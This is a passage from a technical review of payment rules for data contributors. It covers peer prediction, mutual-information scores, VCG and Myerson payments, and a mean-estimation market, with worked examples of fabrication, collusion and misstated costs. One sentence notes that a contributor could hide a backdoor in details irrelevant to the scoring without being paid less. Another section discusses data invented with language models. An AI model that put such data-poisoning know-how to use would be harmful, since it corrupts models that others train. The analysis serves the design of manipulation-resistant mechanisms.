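Without the logarithm, A could gain by exaggerating the evidence. Suppose A runs one test but reports the result twice, as if two tests had agreed. If the score were the PMI itself, this would raise A's expected score from 1.13 to 1.19. With the logarithm, the expected score falls from 0.066 to 0.048, because the exaggerated certainty lowers A's score more when B disagrees than it raises it when B agrees.

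### Truthful and sensitive rules

Chen, Shen and Zheng call a rule truthful if no contributor can expect to gain by misreporting when the others are honest. This requirement is weak, since paying everyone the same fixed sum satisfies it. They therefore add a stronger one, sensitivity, under which a contributor must earn strictly less for a report that leads to the wrong conclusions about $\theta$.

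Their rule has this property if the others' data reveal enough about $\theta$. If $\theta$ has $n$ possible values, each producing a different distribution of data, the others need to supply at least $n - 1$ records. The machine has two possible states, so B's single test is enough.

Even a sensitive rule doesn't penalise changes that leave the conclusions about $\theta$ the same. If $\theta$ is the rate of a disease, a contributor could alter every detail of the patients' records that is irrelevant to that rate, or hide a backdoor in those details, without being paid less.

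For measurements that follow a bell curve with a known spread, Chen, Shen and Zheng say the score depends only on the number of records, so it would detect copying and withholding but not a false average. This appears to be a mistake. The formula that Chen, Qi and colleagues later derived for such data also includes the averages, so a false average does lower the expected score. For the same reason, the score can be arbitrarily low when two honest datasets happen to differ widely, which causes a problem for the payments.

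### How much honesty earns

Scores can be negative, so Chen, Shen and Zheng convert them into payments between zero and an equal share of a fixed budget $B$:

$$r_i=\frac{B}{n}\cdot\frac{s_i-L}{R-L}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the contributor's score, $n$ is the number of contributors, and $L$ and $R$ are lower and upper limits on the score. The total payment never exceeds the budget but is usually less, so the rule doesn't achieve budget balance.

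The limits determine how strong the incentive is. The table shows A's expected payment with a budget of 16, of which A can earn at most 8. The first payment column uses the lowest and highest scores that can occur in the example. The second uses the wider limits that the paper derives for any problem with finitely many possibilities.

| What A does | Chance of agreeing with B | Expected score | Payment, exact limits | Payment, general limits |
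|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports honestly | 68% | 0.07 | 5.44 | 7.01 |
| Reports at random without testing | 50% | −0.07 | 4.00 | 6.80 |
| Tests and reports the opposite | 32% | −0.21 | 2.56 | 6.59 |

With the general limits, a random guess earns 97% as much as an honest test. A would stay honest after running the test, but would do better not to run it if it cost more than 0.21. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that someone with no data can submit fake data and expect a positive payment, and that the problem gets worse if they can open several accounts. This happens because contributors are guaranteed never to have to pay, so bad reports cannot be punished.

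They therefore assume that the payer can verify identities, so that each contributor submits one dataset and receives one payment. Without this check, A could open two accounts and submit the same invented result from both, while B tests honestly. Each of A's accounts would then have a matching report among the "others". With exact limits, A could expect 8.74 in total, compared with 5.44 for an honest test from one account.

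### Predicting the others' data

The PMI formula requires a statistical model of the data, and bounded payments are possible only for some models. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a prediction task whose score is naturally bounded. For data that consist of single numbers, the task works as follows.

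1. The payer picks one record $T$ at random from the other contributors' data and calls the rest of their data $Z$.
2. The payer calculates $F_Z(T)$, the share of records in $Z$ that are no larger than $T$.
3. From the contributor's submission $Y_i$ and a known prior, the payer works out the best forecast of that share.
4. The contributor's loss is the squared error of the forecast:

$$L_i=\big(\mathbb{E}[F_Z(T)\,|\,Y_i,T]-F_Z(T)\big)^2.$$

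If the contributor's data imply a share of 50% and the true share is 40%, the loss is 0.01. The payment is $\frac{B}{m}(1-L_i)$, where $m$ is the number of contributors. Because the payer already uses the submission as well as possible, a contributor whose peers are honest cannot expect to improve the forecast by changing the data. For texts and images, a neural network turns each record into a list of numbers, and the payer averages the losses for all of them.

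Clinton and colleagues point out that the common two-sample tests, which measure how much two samples differ, are not provably truthful when used to penalise contributors. A small honest sample is often unrepresentative, and a contributor can make it look more typical by inventing records.

Suppose contributors flip the same possibly biased coin, and their prior knowledge is equivalent to having seen two heads and two tails. A contributor who then flips two heads should expect heads about two thirds of the time, but the sample is all heads. If the penalty is the difference between the contributor's average and everyone else's, and the others have very many flips, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.33. Adding one invented tail lowers it to 0.15. Under the rule of Clinton and colleagues, the payer already forecasts two thirds after two heads, so an invented tail would only make the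 forecast worse.

Their simulations confirm the weakness. With coin-flip data, each of three standard tests rewarded at least one of two ways of padding the data, while their own rule penalised both. One was the difference in averages, which earlier work had used to buy estimates of a mean. With data from a bell curve, only the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, rewarded inserting invented points between the real ones.

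### More data, slightly more money

More genuine records improve the forecast and so reduce the expected loss. Clinton and colleagues prove that one extra record reduces the expected loss by the expected squared change it causes in the forecast. The reduction is therefore above zero unless the record could not have changed the forecast.

However, the effect on the payment is small. For continuous data, the expected loss of an honest contributor is at most

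$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{|X_i|}+\frac{1}{|Z|}\right),$$

where $|X_i|$ is the number of the contributor's own records. If $Z$ contains 900 records, the limit is 0.17 for a contributor with one record, 0.017 for ten and 0.0019 for a hundred. With a maximum payment of 8, the first contributor can expect at least 6.66, so the other 99 records would bring at most another 1.34. This rule is meant for people who already have their data. A payer who wants them to collect more has to set the penalty according to the cost of collection.

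### Data fabricated by generative models

Computing the best forecast is impractical for texts and images because nobody has a good prior for them. Clinton and colleagues therefore developed a version that needs no prior and instead forecasts with the share of the contributor's own records that are no larger than $T$. The payer can also mix in some of the others' data to make this share less erratic.

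In the text experiment, each contributor had 500 or 2,500 questions about Wikipedia articles. One contributor doubled its dataset by showing real questions to Llama 3.2, a language model with one billion parameters, and asking for more in the same style. In the image experiment, a contributor doubled a collection of flower photographs by using a small diffusion model to generate a variation of each one. The table gives the average losses for honest and padded submissions. Figures are comparable only within a cell, because the tests use different scales.

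| Method | 500 questions, honest / padded | 2,500 questions, honest / padded | 1,000 images, honest / padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version without a prior | 0.0003 / 0.0011 | 0.00003 / 0.0005 | 0.0002 / 0.0032 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 0.038 / 0.052 | 0.013 / 0.031 | 0.029 / 0.074 |
| Ordinary Cramér-von Mises test | 0.15 / 0.86 | 0.16 / 3.28 | 0.15 / 4.55 |
| Difference in averages | 0.0043 / 0.0095 | 0.0015 / 0.0069 | 0.016 / 0.090 |

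All four methods penalised the fabricated data, so the experiments don't show that the new one works better. The experiments also used only small generators, and better ones might produce data that are harder to tell from real data.

The financial penalties would also be tiny. If the payer used the payment formula above, doubling the 500 questions with invented ones would cost the contributor 0.08% of the maximum payment. For the images, it would be 0.3%. A payer could multiply the penalty, but making it large enough to matter could make some payments negative.

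Clinton and colleagues emphasise that only their method is provably close to truthful. For the version without a prior, they prove that misreporting can lower the expected loss by at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac14\left(\frac{1}{|X_i|+|W|}+\frac{1}{|Z|}\right),$$

where $|W|$ is the number of records the payer mixes in. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because $\varepsilon$ is also an upper limit on the honest loss. The theorem would therefore hold even if a clever fabrication brought the loss down to zero. In the experiment with 500 questions, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0005 and the measured honest loss was 0.0003. The theorem guarantees that contributors have little to gain from inventing data, but not that they have anything to lose.

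### Mutual information with a test set

Chen, Qi and colleagues return to mutual information but compare each dataset with a test set instead of other contributors' data. They also found a formula for the score that avoids adding up over all values of $\theta$:

$$\log\frac{p(\eta|D)\,p(\eta|T)}{p(\eta)\,p(\eta|D,T)}.$$

$T$ is now the test set, and $\eta$ can be any single value of $\theta$, since every value gives the same result. In the machine example, with B's result as the test set and "faulty" as $\eta$, the value inside the logarithm is again 0.8 × 0.8/(0.5 × 0.94) = 1.36.

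The payer still needs trustworthy test data, but the score is harder to manipulate than test accuracy. In one experiment, the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images with irrelevant background colours. Discarding good images until the colours matched those in the test set raised accuracy, even though it only removed information. The researchers compared this with discarding the same number of mislabelled images, and repeated the comparison on two other datasets. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

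| Images | Wrong labels removed: score / accuracy | Good images removed to match the test: score / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | +13.59 / +0.31 | −13.96 / +0.54 |
| Planes and cars | +1.53 / +7.29 | −4.68 / +0.82 |
| Cats and dogs | +20.95 / +2.74 | −2.75 / +1.00 |

A payer who rewarded accuracy would have paid for both changes, and with the digits would have paid more for the harmful one. However, the extra accuracy is a real benefit if the test set resembles the cases in which the payer will use the model. Removing good data can help an ordinary learning method, though not a perfect one.

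They also tried the score on data for teaching a language model human preferences. Three ways of choosing 5,000 examples gave these results:

- Varied examples scored 40.97. The model reached 92.16% accuracy on test data from the same source and 57.60% on judgments by Reddit users.
- Random examples scored 40.49, with accuracies of 92.24% and 57.48%.
- Near-duplicates scored 25.80, with accuracies of 92.61% and 57.12%.

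The score ranked the three selections in the same order as their accuracy on the Reddit data and in the reverse order of their accuracy on the original source. But the accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point, so this is weak evidence.

Chen, Qi and colleagues report that the score can fail when the datasets are too small to train a useful model, or so large that the samples drawn from them overlap. The absolute scores, unlike the rankings, depend heavily on the prior, so a payer who converts scores into money would have to justify the choice of prior.

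### When everyone tells the same lie

Honesty is provably an equilibrium in peer prediction, but it isn't the only one. If B always reports a fault without testing the machine, A's best choice is to do the same. Their reports then always match, and with exact limits each receives 8 instead of the 5.44 they would expect from honest tests.

This is called an uninformative equilibrium, and *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) calls such equilibria inevitable in peer prediction. A payer can at least make them less attractive. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes a market in which everyone earns nothing if all give the same uninformative report. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) doesn't remove equilibria other than honesty, but makes them pay less than honesty when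 there are two possible answers.

When contributors answer many similar questions, a common solution is to reward agreement on the same question and subtract agreement on different questions. People who always say "faulty" agree equally often in both cases, so they earn nothing. Honest contributors in the machine example would agree 68% of the time about the same machine and 50% of the time about different machines, so they would be rewarded for the difference of 18 percentage points.

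Chen, Shen and Zheng's version for data collected daily works on a similar principle. It compares each contributor's data with the others' data from the same day and from the following day. The scores are bounded for any kind of data if the days are independent of one another. In the machine example, their suggested function gives expected scores, before conversion into payments, of 1.33 for honest tests and 1.31 for always reporting a fault.

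This comparison can't detect some lies. If both contributors report the opposite of what they find, they agree as often as honest ones do. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that for a large class of rules in which the payer doesn't know the prior, honesty can never earn strictly more than every such relabelling. They also give a rule under which honesty earns as much as any relabelling and more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. Relabelling is probably a minor danger, since it takes contributors as much work as honesty and the payer could detect it by checking a few known answers.

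A more worrying problem is that contributors can coordinate on something easy to observe that changes from one question to the next. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* argues that the usual defences assume each person sees only one signal per item, when there are many. In the daily version, contributors who report a fault whenever a public coin toss comes up heads would score 1.38, more than honest contributors would.

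### Language models as a shared shortcut

Language models provide such a shortcut for many kinds of data. If several workers have the same chatbot label their images or texts, their answers agree closely without any human judgment. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that the payer also get labels from a language model and reward workers only for agreement that these labels don't explain.

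The payer groups questions to which the model gave the same answer. Two workers earn a point if they give the same answer to one of these questions, and lose a point if one worker's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question. Workers who copy the model give the same answer throughout the group, so their gains and losses cancel out. Honest workers sometimes disagree with the model on the same questions, which earns them a positive score.

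Protecting against every kind of cheating would require the payer's labels to explain almost all the agreement between different workers' chatbots. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two collections of subjective labels with five common language models and found that some unexplained agreement usually remained. But after accounting for the payer's labels, human answers agreed more strongly than the chatbots' did, as long as the payer and the workers used the same model. That is enough to detect workers who copy the chatbot or guess on some questions, but not enough against someone who works out the honest answer and then mixes it with the chatbot's.

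Fabricated datasets raise the same problem. In Clinton and colleagues' experiments, one contributor invented data while the others were honest. If most contributors invented data with the same generator, their datasets would resemble one another, and the honest contributor's would differ from the rest.

### Collusion by a few

A group of contributors can gain by colluding even if it doesn't include everyone. Suppose three contributors, A, B and C, each test the machine once, with a budget of 16 and exact limits. If all are honest, each has an expected payment of 3.86. If A and B agree to report a fault without testing, their expected payments rise to 4.37 each, while C, who stays honest, has an expected payment of only 2.67.

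*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) works out payments that resist collusion in several situations, which differ in how many people collude, whether they can coordinate different lies, and whether they can share the money. No payment rule prevents collusion if everyone can take part, coordinate different lies, and share the money. A person who controls several accounts can always coordinate their lies and pool their payments, so the danger is greatest when one person controls every account. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of related methods such as peer review, concludes that groups can manipulate most of them and that preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible.

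The evidence on how people behave is mixed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* cites three experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* discusses another experiment, in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed fee than under peer prediction.

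The alternative is to check a random sample of reports against the truth. Suppose the payer pays 8 per report but withholds the payment if a check shows the report to be wrong. Honest tests are wrong 20% of the time and guesses are wrong 50% of the time. If a test costs 0.60, checking just over a quarter of the reports makes honest testing more profitable than guessing, whatever the other contributors do. This works only if the payer can find out the truth in some cases.

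### Accurate but unusual data

Peer prediction can underpay contributors whose data are correct but unlike the others'. Clinton and colleagues assume that everyone's data come from the same distribution. If nine general hospitals and one children's hospital pool their records, the children's hospital's real records may look fabricated.

*Data Distribution Valuation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allows sellers' data to differ, but its method has a similar effect. It values each seller's data by how close the data's distribution is to a reference. If the payer has no trusted reference, the paper recommends using an equal mixture of all the sellers' distributions. If nine hospitals' data have the same distribution and a tenth's differs, the tenth is nine times as far from that mixture as each of the others. In the paper's model, any departure from the true distribution lowers a dataset's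 value, and the most common kind of data has the most influence on what counts as true.

Mutual information is more flexible because the contributors' data don't have to look alike, as long as they are informative about the same $\theta$. A payer who knows how the rate of a disease in children relates to the rate in adults can use the children's records to predict the adults', so a children's hospital would still do best by telling the truth. But it wouldn't be paid for what it knows about diseases that the other hospitals never see. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that the more accurate of two datasets isn't guaranteed a higher payment.

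The contributors' data must also be related only through $\theta$. If two hospitals' scanners have the same fault, the resulting agreement in their data looks like evidence about $\theta$. The payer would have to include the fault in $\theta$ or leave out the affected records.

A contributor can safely report an unusual result only if the payer's prior is right. Suppose contributors know that 90% of machines are sound, but the payer assumes 50%. A contributor whose test shows a fault expects a 62% chance that a colleague's test will show a sound machine, and would earn more by reporting "sound". With the correct prior, agreement on a fault has a PMI of 1.48, against 1.06 for agreement on a sound machine, and the larger reward makes it worthwhile to report the fault honestly. But the payer and the contributors have to share that prior. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a study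 of peer prediction for training language models, calls this requirement the biggest barrier to using the method in practice.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) adds that these rules may treat contributors unfairly because they compare each contributor's data with a different set, made up of everyone else's data. They compare the children's hospital with nine general hospitals, but each general hospital with eight other general hospitals and the children's hospital. A trusted test set that included enough children would remove this disadvantage, but a payer who had one would have much less need for peer prediction.

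## Payment rules that take account of contributors' costs

A contributor can supply genuine data and still lie about what it cost. The payer needs to know contributors' costs to decide how much data to buy from each, but only the contributors know what they spent on collecting and labelling their records, or how much they mind the loss of privacy. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that paying by leave-one-out or Shapley value gives contributors a reason to misstate these costs.

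In their model, each contributor $j$ reports a cost factor $\hat c_j$, and the payer buys the amounts $w$ that maximise the reported net benefit,

$$v(w)-\sum_j \hat c_j f_j(w).$$

Here $v$ is the value of the purchased data to the payer, $f_j$ measures how much contributor $j$ shares, and the contributor's real cost is $c_jf_j$. The payer knows what the data are worth, so the contributors' costs are the only private information. A contributor never sells more data by reporting a higher cost.

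### Why the usual values reward false costs

A's reported cost affects how much data the payer buys from each contributor, and therefore A's leave-one-out payment. If A's and B's data are substitutes and A reports a higher cost, the payer buys less from A and more from B. B's extra data make up for much of the loss, so A's payment falls less than A's real costs do. The formula does not charge A for what the extra data cost B.

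Suppose $x$ units of data are worth $12x-x^2$ to the payer, up to six units, and a contributor who sells $w$ units bears a cost of $cw^2$. The true $c$ is 1 for both contributors, A and B. If both are honest, the payer buys two units from each. These four units are worth 32, and each contributor bears a cost of 4. Without A, the payer would buy three units from B, worth 27. A is therefore paid the difference, 5, and makes a profit of 1. The table shows what happens when A misstates its cost while B stays honest. The last column gives A's profit under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which is worked out below.

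| A's reported cost factor | Units from A / B | Value to payer | A's real cost | Profit, leave-one-out | Profit, Shapley | Profit, VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 / 1.5 | 33.75 | 9.00 | −2.25 | 10.38 | 4.50 |
| 1 (true) | 2 / 2 | 32.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 12.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1.2 / 2.4 | 30.24 | 1.44 | 1.80 | 10.18 | 5.04 |

Under leave-one-out, A does best by claiming exactly twice its true cost. B gains even more than A does, as its payment rises from 5 to 10.24, because A's data now look expensive and the payer would be much worse off without B. The payer's surplus falls from 22 to 16.76. If B responds by also misreporting its cost, both end up reporting about 1.62, each makes a profit of 3.80, and the payer keeps 15.70.

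Whether a contributor gains by overstating or understating its cost depends on the data. If A's data make B's more useful, the payer buys less from both when A claims a higher cost, so A does better by understating it.

The Shapley value makes it harder to predict whether A will overstate or understate its cost, because it also counts the value of what the payer would buy if A were the only contributor. Reporting a low cost makes this hypothetical purchase larger, and A never has to deliver it. In the example, this incentive to understate slightly outweighs the incentive to overstate, and A could gain 0.02 by claiming a cost of 0.94. If both contributors' true costs were a quarter as high, A would do best to overstate its cost by about 22%.

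Fan and colleagues simulated a payer who buys estimates of an average from three contributors. For a contributor with a true cost factor of 5, the most profitable report was 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under Shapley. The report of 8 raised the social cost (the payer's remaining error plus the contributors' costs) by 8%. They give an increase of only 2% for leave-one-out, but their formula uses a report of 6 instead of 9. Social cost can only grow as the report moves further above the truth, so the increase at 9 must be at least 8%.

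These losses are small compared with the size of the lies. In the example of A and B, A's claim of 2 also lowers the total net benefit by only 4%, but it lowers the payer's surplus by 24%, so false costs can hurt the payer more than the market as a whole.

### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

The VCG rule, also discussed under regression, pays contributors for their effect on everyone else. If the reports are honest, the calculation for A is as follows.

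1. The payer chooses the best amounts, which are two units from each contributor.
2. The payer adds up the net benefit to everyone except A. This is the value of 32 minus B's cost of 4, or 28.
3. The payer works out the net benefit if A were absent: 27 minus B's cost of 9, or 18.
4. A receives the difference, 10.

A's profit is then 10 − 4 = 6, which is also the amount by which A's participation raises the total net benefit, from 18 to 24. A cannot change the 18, so A's profit is highest when the total is highest. The payer maximises this total and needs A's true cost to do so correctly, so reporting the true cost is a dominant strategy for A.

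The payment is 5 higher than under leave-one-out because it includes what A's participation saves B, whose cost falls from 9 to 4. Since A receives credit for this saving, A no longer gains by pushing work onto B.

### Myerson payments

Roger Myerson's rule from auction theory starts from the reported cost and adds a premium:

$$p_j=\hat c_j f_j(\hat c_j)+\int_{\hat c_j}^{\infty} f_j(u)\,du.$$

Here $f_j(u)$ is how much the contributor would share after reporting a cost factor of $u$. In the example, $f_A(u)=36/(2u+1)^2$. An honest A receives its cost of 4 plus a premium of 6, the same total of 10 as under VCG. If A claims a cost factor of 2, it receives 2.88 plus a premium of 3.60, and its profit drops from 6 to 5.04. A gains an extra 1.44 on the data it still shares but loses 2.40 of the premium, the part from cost factors between 1 and 2.

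Fan and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can pay less without making some contributors lose by taking part. The argument compares two possible true costs, $c<c'$. A contributor with cost $c$ must not gain by claiming $c'$, and a contributor with cost $c'$ must not gain by claiming $c$. Together, these conditions give

$$c'\,[f(c)-f(c')]\ \ge\ p(c)-p(c')\ \ge\ c\,[f(c)-f(c')].$$

As $c'$ approaches $c$, the two limits meet, so the honesty requirement determines how the payment must change with the report. Payments under two truthful rules that buy the same amounts can therefore differ only by a constant. A contributor whose cost is so high that the payer buys nothing would receive only this constant, so the constant can't be negative if everyone is to take part willingly. Myerson's rule sets it to zero.

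The proof takes the amounts bought as given. A payer with a good idea of the likely costs could spend less by buying less than the efficient amount from expensive contributors.

Fan and colleagues also prove that the Myerson and VCG payments are equal when the amounts are unrestricted. They are probably equal more widely, since VCG also pays nothing to a contributor who sells nothing.

### What the payer can afford

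In the example, the two contributors receive 20 in total for data worth 32, so the payer keeps 12. Under the Shapley value, the payer would pay out all 32. Fan and colleagues show that a payer never loses money under Myerson payments if the data has diminishing returns, and that several payers can split the cost according to how much each benefits.

Payment rules that take account of costs do not solve the problem of data that complement each other. If A's and B's data are worthless separately and worth 16 together, and each costs 3, the VCG rule pays each contributor 16 − 3 = 13. The total of 26 is more than the data are worth. A can collect even more by dividing its data between two indispensable accounts that each report a cost of 1.50. Each account then receives 11.50, so A collects 23 instead of 13 without lying about its total cost.

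The payer may also be able to lie, because a company may be the only one that knows how much a better model is worth to it. Suppose providing data costs A 3 and the data are worth 10 to the company. To keep both sides honest with VCG payments, A would have to receive 10 while the company paid only 3, and someone else would have to supply the other 7. Fan and colleagues prove that no payment rule can guarantee honesty on both sides, willing participation, no deficit and efficient purchases at the same time.

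Computation is also an obstacle. VCG needs an extra training run for each contributor, and Myerson's formula requires finding the best purchase at every higher cost the contributor might have reported. *A Theory of Data Acquisition and Pricing at Scale* describes the repeated retraining needed for exact values as infeasible in practice. Approximating the best purchase can undo the guarantee, because honesty is optimal only if the payer maximises the net benefit. The problem is milder in an example from *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, a later version of Fan and colleagues' paper. There, the contributors are authors whose texts a language model looks up before it answers, so leaving out one author's texts requires no retraining.

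### A market in which contributors may invent data

Myerson and VCG payments assume that contributors deliver the data they are paid for. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, study the opposite case, in which everyone knows the costs but contributors may make up data instead of collecting it.

Their contributors all take readings of the same quantity. The readings follow a bell curve with a known variance $\sigma^2$ and an unknown mean. A broker collects the readings, sells sets of various sizes to buyers who want to estimate the mean, and passes the revenue to the contributors.

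At least two contributors must take readings, because a sole contributor could invent them unchecked. The least expensive arrangement is for the second cheapest contributor to take one reading and the cheapest to take the rest. If everyone were honest, the broker would have the cheapest contributor take them all.

1. For each possible number of readings, find the price list that brings in the most revenue. Buyers must not pay more than the data are worth to them or prefer another buyer's deal.
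2. Choose the number $N$ for which revenue minus collection costs is highest.
3. Ask the cheapest contributor for $N_1=N-1$ readings and the second cheapest for $N_2=1$.
4. Compare the averages $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ of the two submissions, and adjust both the prices and the payments accordingly.

A contributor who submits the requested number of readings receives

$$\pi_i=c_iN_i+W\frac{N_i}{N}+d_i\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{N_1}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N_2}\Big)-d_i(\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2)^2,\qquad d_i=\frac{c_iN_i^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

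The first two terms reimburse the cost and share out the expected profit $W$. The last term penalizes disagreement, and the term before it refunds the average penalty that honest contributors would incur by chance. The factor $d_i$ makes it most profitable to take exactly $N_i$ readings. A contributor who submits the wrong number of readings still pays the penalty but receives none of the other terms.

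Suppose readings cost the first contributor 1 each and the second 2 each, the variance is 1, and the broker sells ten readings for an expected 20. The first contributor takes nine readings and the second takes one, so collection costs 11 and leaves a profit of 9. The first contributor can expect 17.10 and the second 2.90. If the first takes only four readings and pads them to nine without changing their average, it saves 5, but its average is less accurate and the expected penalty rises from 90 to 101.25.

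### How far the three properties hold together

Chen and colleagues prove that their rule combines budget balance, participation and honesty. The budget always balances, because the buyers' prices contain the same adjustment as the contributors' payments. Honesty is only a Nash equilibrium, but no rule can guarantee anything stronger in this market. Securing honesty lowers profit by the difference between the two contributors' costs for one reading, from 10 to 9 in the example, and no rule can achieve a higher profit in any equilibrium.

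Participation is the weakest of the three, since contributors and buyers benefit only on average. In the example, an honest first contributor would lose money about 30% of the time because the second contributor's single reading is noisy. The averages have a 6% chance of differing by 2 or more. At a difference of 2, the first contributor would owe the broker 216.90, and the buyers would receive money along with their data. Few people would sign such a contract for an expected profit of 8.10, and a contributor who could refuse to pay would have less reason to be honest.

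Chen and colleagues point out that payments vary less when several contributors tie for the lowest cost and divide the work. If both contributors had a cost of 1 per reading and took five readings each, the standard deviation of the first contributor's payment would fall from 127 to 14.

Like other rules that check submissions against each other, this one fails if the contributors collude. Two contributors who submitted the same invented average would share 112.22 and spend nothing. The rule also checks only averages, so it can secure only an honest average. Chen and colleagues expect that models with more parameters would require the second contributor to supply more data for the comparison, making the check more expensive.

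### A proposal for language-model data

*Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction for text data in which honesty is meant to be a dominant strategy, meaning each contributor's best choice whatever the others do. The payer divides each contributor's reported cost by a quality score and by an estimate of how much the data improve the model. Contributors with the lowest results win until their reported costs use up the budget. Each winner then receives a payment, called the critical payment, based on the costs they could have reported and still won.

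The payment formula mistakenly pays each winner the lowest cost they could have reported and still won. Since lowering a winning report never makes it lose, that amount is zero and nobody would be paid. An auction of this kind has to pay each winner the highest cost they could have reported and still won. With that correction, payments can exceed the budget, because the selection step limits only the total of the reported costs. Suppose the budget is 10 and two equally useful contributors report costs of 3 and 4. Both win, but they could have reported up to 6 and 7 respectively and still won, so the payer owes 13.

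Even a corrected auction would ensure honesty only about costs. The proof assumes that contributors can't manipulate the quality score or the estimated improvement. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues suggest estimating the improvement with influence functions, but in experiments by Wang and colleagues, contributors multiplied their pay under influence scores by slightly altering their images. The quality score rewards recent dates and completed metadata fields, which are easy to fake. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues also report no experiments to support their statement that the auction obtains more useful data than paying by volume.

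### Honest costs and honest data

Being truthful about costs and being truthful about data are separate properties, and a rule can secure either one without the other.

Suppose A is paid under VCG and invents data that the payer mistakes for real. Inventing the data costs nothing, so A can truthfully report a cost of zero. In the example with A and B, the payer would then buy all six units from A for 18, and A's profit would be three times what it earns with genuine data.

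The mean-estimation market has the opposite gap, because a contributor could gain by overstating costs if the broker had to ask for them. If the first contributor claimed a cost of 1.90 per reading instead of 1, and the broker still wanted ten readings for the same revenue, the contributor's reimbursement would rise by 8.10 while their share of the profit would fall by only 7.29.

| Payment rule | Honesty about costs | Honesty about data |
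|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, Shapley | Not secured | Depends on the test and on what contributors know |
| Myerson, VCG | Dominant strategy, if the payer knows what the data are worth and each contributor has one account | Assumed |
| Mean-estimation market | Not needed, because costs are public | Nash equilibrium, for the average only |
| Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues' auction, with the payment corrected | Dominant strategy, if nobody can manipulate the scores | Assumed |

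Chen and colleagues leave the case of private costs to future work. Combining the two kinds of rule is difficult because each requires as an input what the other is meant to determine. VCG requires the value of the data, and the penalty in the mean-estimation market has to match the cost of collecting the data. If the broker believed that the first contributor's readings cost 0.50 instead of 1, the penalty would be half as large, and the contributor would do best to take six readings and invent the other three.

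## Who sets the measure and who knows it

Every rule for paying by value depends on someone choosing how to measure it, and contributors who know the measure can shape their data to fit. Sometimes they need to know only the formula. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* shows how to inflate several scores that use no test set. One of these, information gain, rewards data for how certain they make the model. Contributors can raise it by submitting copies, and it usually doesn't depend on the values the model is supposed to predict. A contributor could therefore submit real descriptions of houses with false prices without lowering their score, while everyone else gets a worse model.

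When the score depends on a test set, contributors need to know something about that set to manipulate the score, but not necessarily much. When Chen, Qi and colleagues discarded good images to match the test set's background colours, they needed only the mix of colours for each digit, not the test images. A description of the test set could therefore be enough. They also cite 2025 work by Mizrahi and colleagues, in which choosing pretraining data to match certain benchmarks raised scores on those benchmarks but significantly lowered performance on other tasks.

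A contributor who wants to hold back competitors can use the same knowledge to add noise only to records unlike anything in the test, losing little pay.

### A truthful score with a hidden test

The 2026 paper proposes a rule meant to reward both useful data and honesty. The payer keeps the test set $T^*$ secret and trains a Bayesian model, which starts from a stated prior and assigns probabilities to possible outcomes. The value of the data $D_C$ from a group of contributors $C$ is

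$$v(D_C)=\log p(T^*|D_C)-\log p(T^*).$$

The score is how much the group's data raise the log-probability that the model gives to the test set. For a single dataset, it is the same score Chen, Qi and colleagues use. The paper uses it as the utility function, and each contributor's payment is a semivalue of that function, such as the Shapley value.

Using the Shapley value can change who earns more when data overlap. In one of the paper's examples, the first contributor has 400 records, the second has 300 different ones, and the third has 250 that the first also holds. When each contributor's data are valued separately, the third's score slightly higher than the second's, 0.135 against 0.131. Under the Shapley value, the second contributor earns more than the third, 0.049 against 0.042, because the third's records add little when the first's are already included.

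The paper defines a contributor's true dataset $\bar D_i$ as one that captures everything the contributor knows. Correcting a faulty reading therefore counts as honest. The rule is truthful if, for every alternative dataset $D_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_i(D_i)\mid\bar D_i\right]\le\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_i(\bar D_i)\mid\bar D_i\right].$$

The expectation covers everything the contributor doesn't know, namely the test set and the other contributors' data. The proof runs as follows.

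1. A semivalue is a weighted sum of differences $v(D_C\cup D_i)-v(D_C)$, and none of the weights is negative.
2. The contributor cannot change $v(D_C)$, which depends only on the other contributors and the test set.
3. The remaining part, $v(D_C\cup D_i)$, is a logarithmic score for a forecast of the test set, so, as in peer prediction, the true data give the highest score on average.
4. Honesty therefore maximises the expected value of every term in the sum.

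The guarantee requires contributors to accept the payer's model and prior, believe that the test set comes from the distribution the model describes, and expect one another to be honest. Each contributor must have only one account. Most importantly, nobody must know the test set.

The example of the machine that is equally likely to be sound or faulty shows how important the last condition is. Suppose A and B each run a test that is right 80% of the time, and the payer uses the result of a third such test as the test set. The table gives A's and B's expected Shapley values if B is honest.

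| What A does | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|
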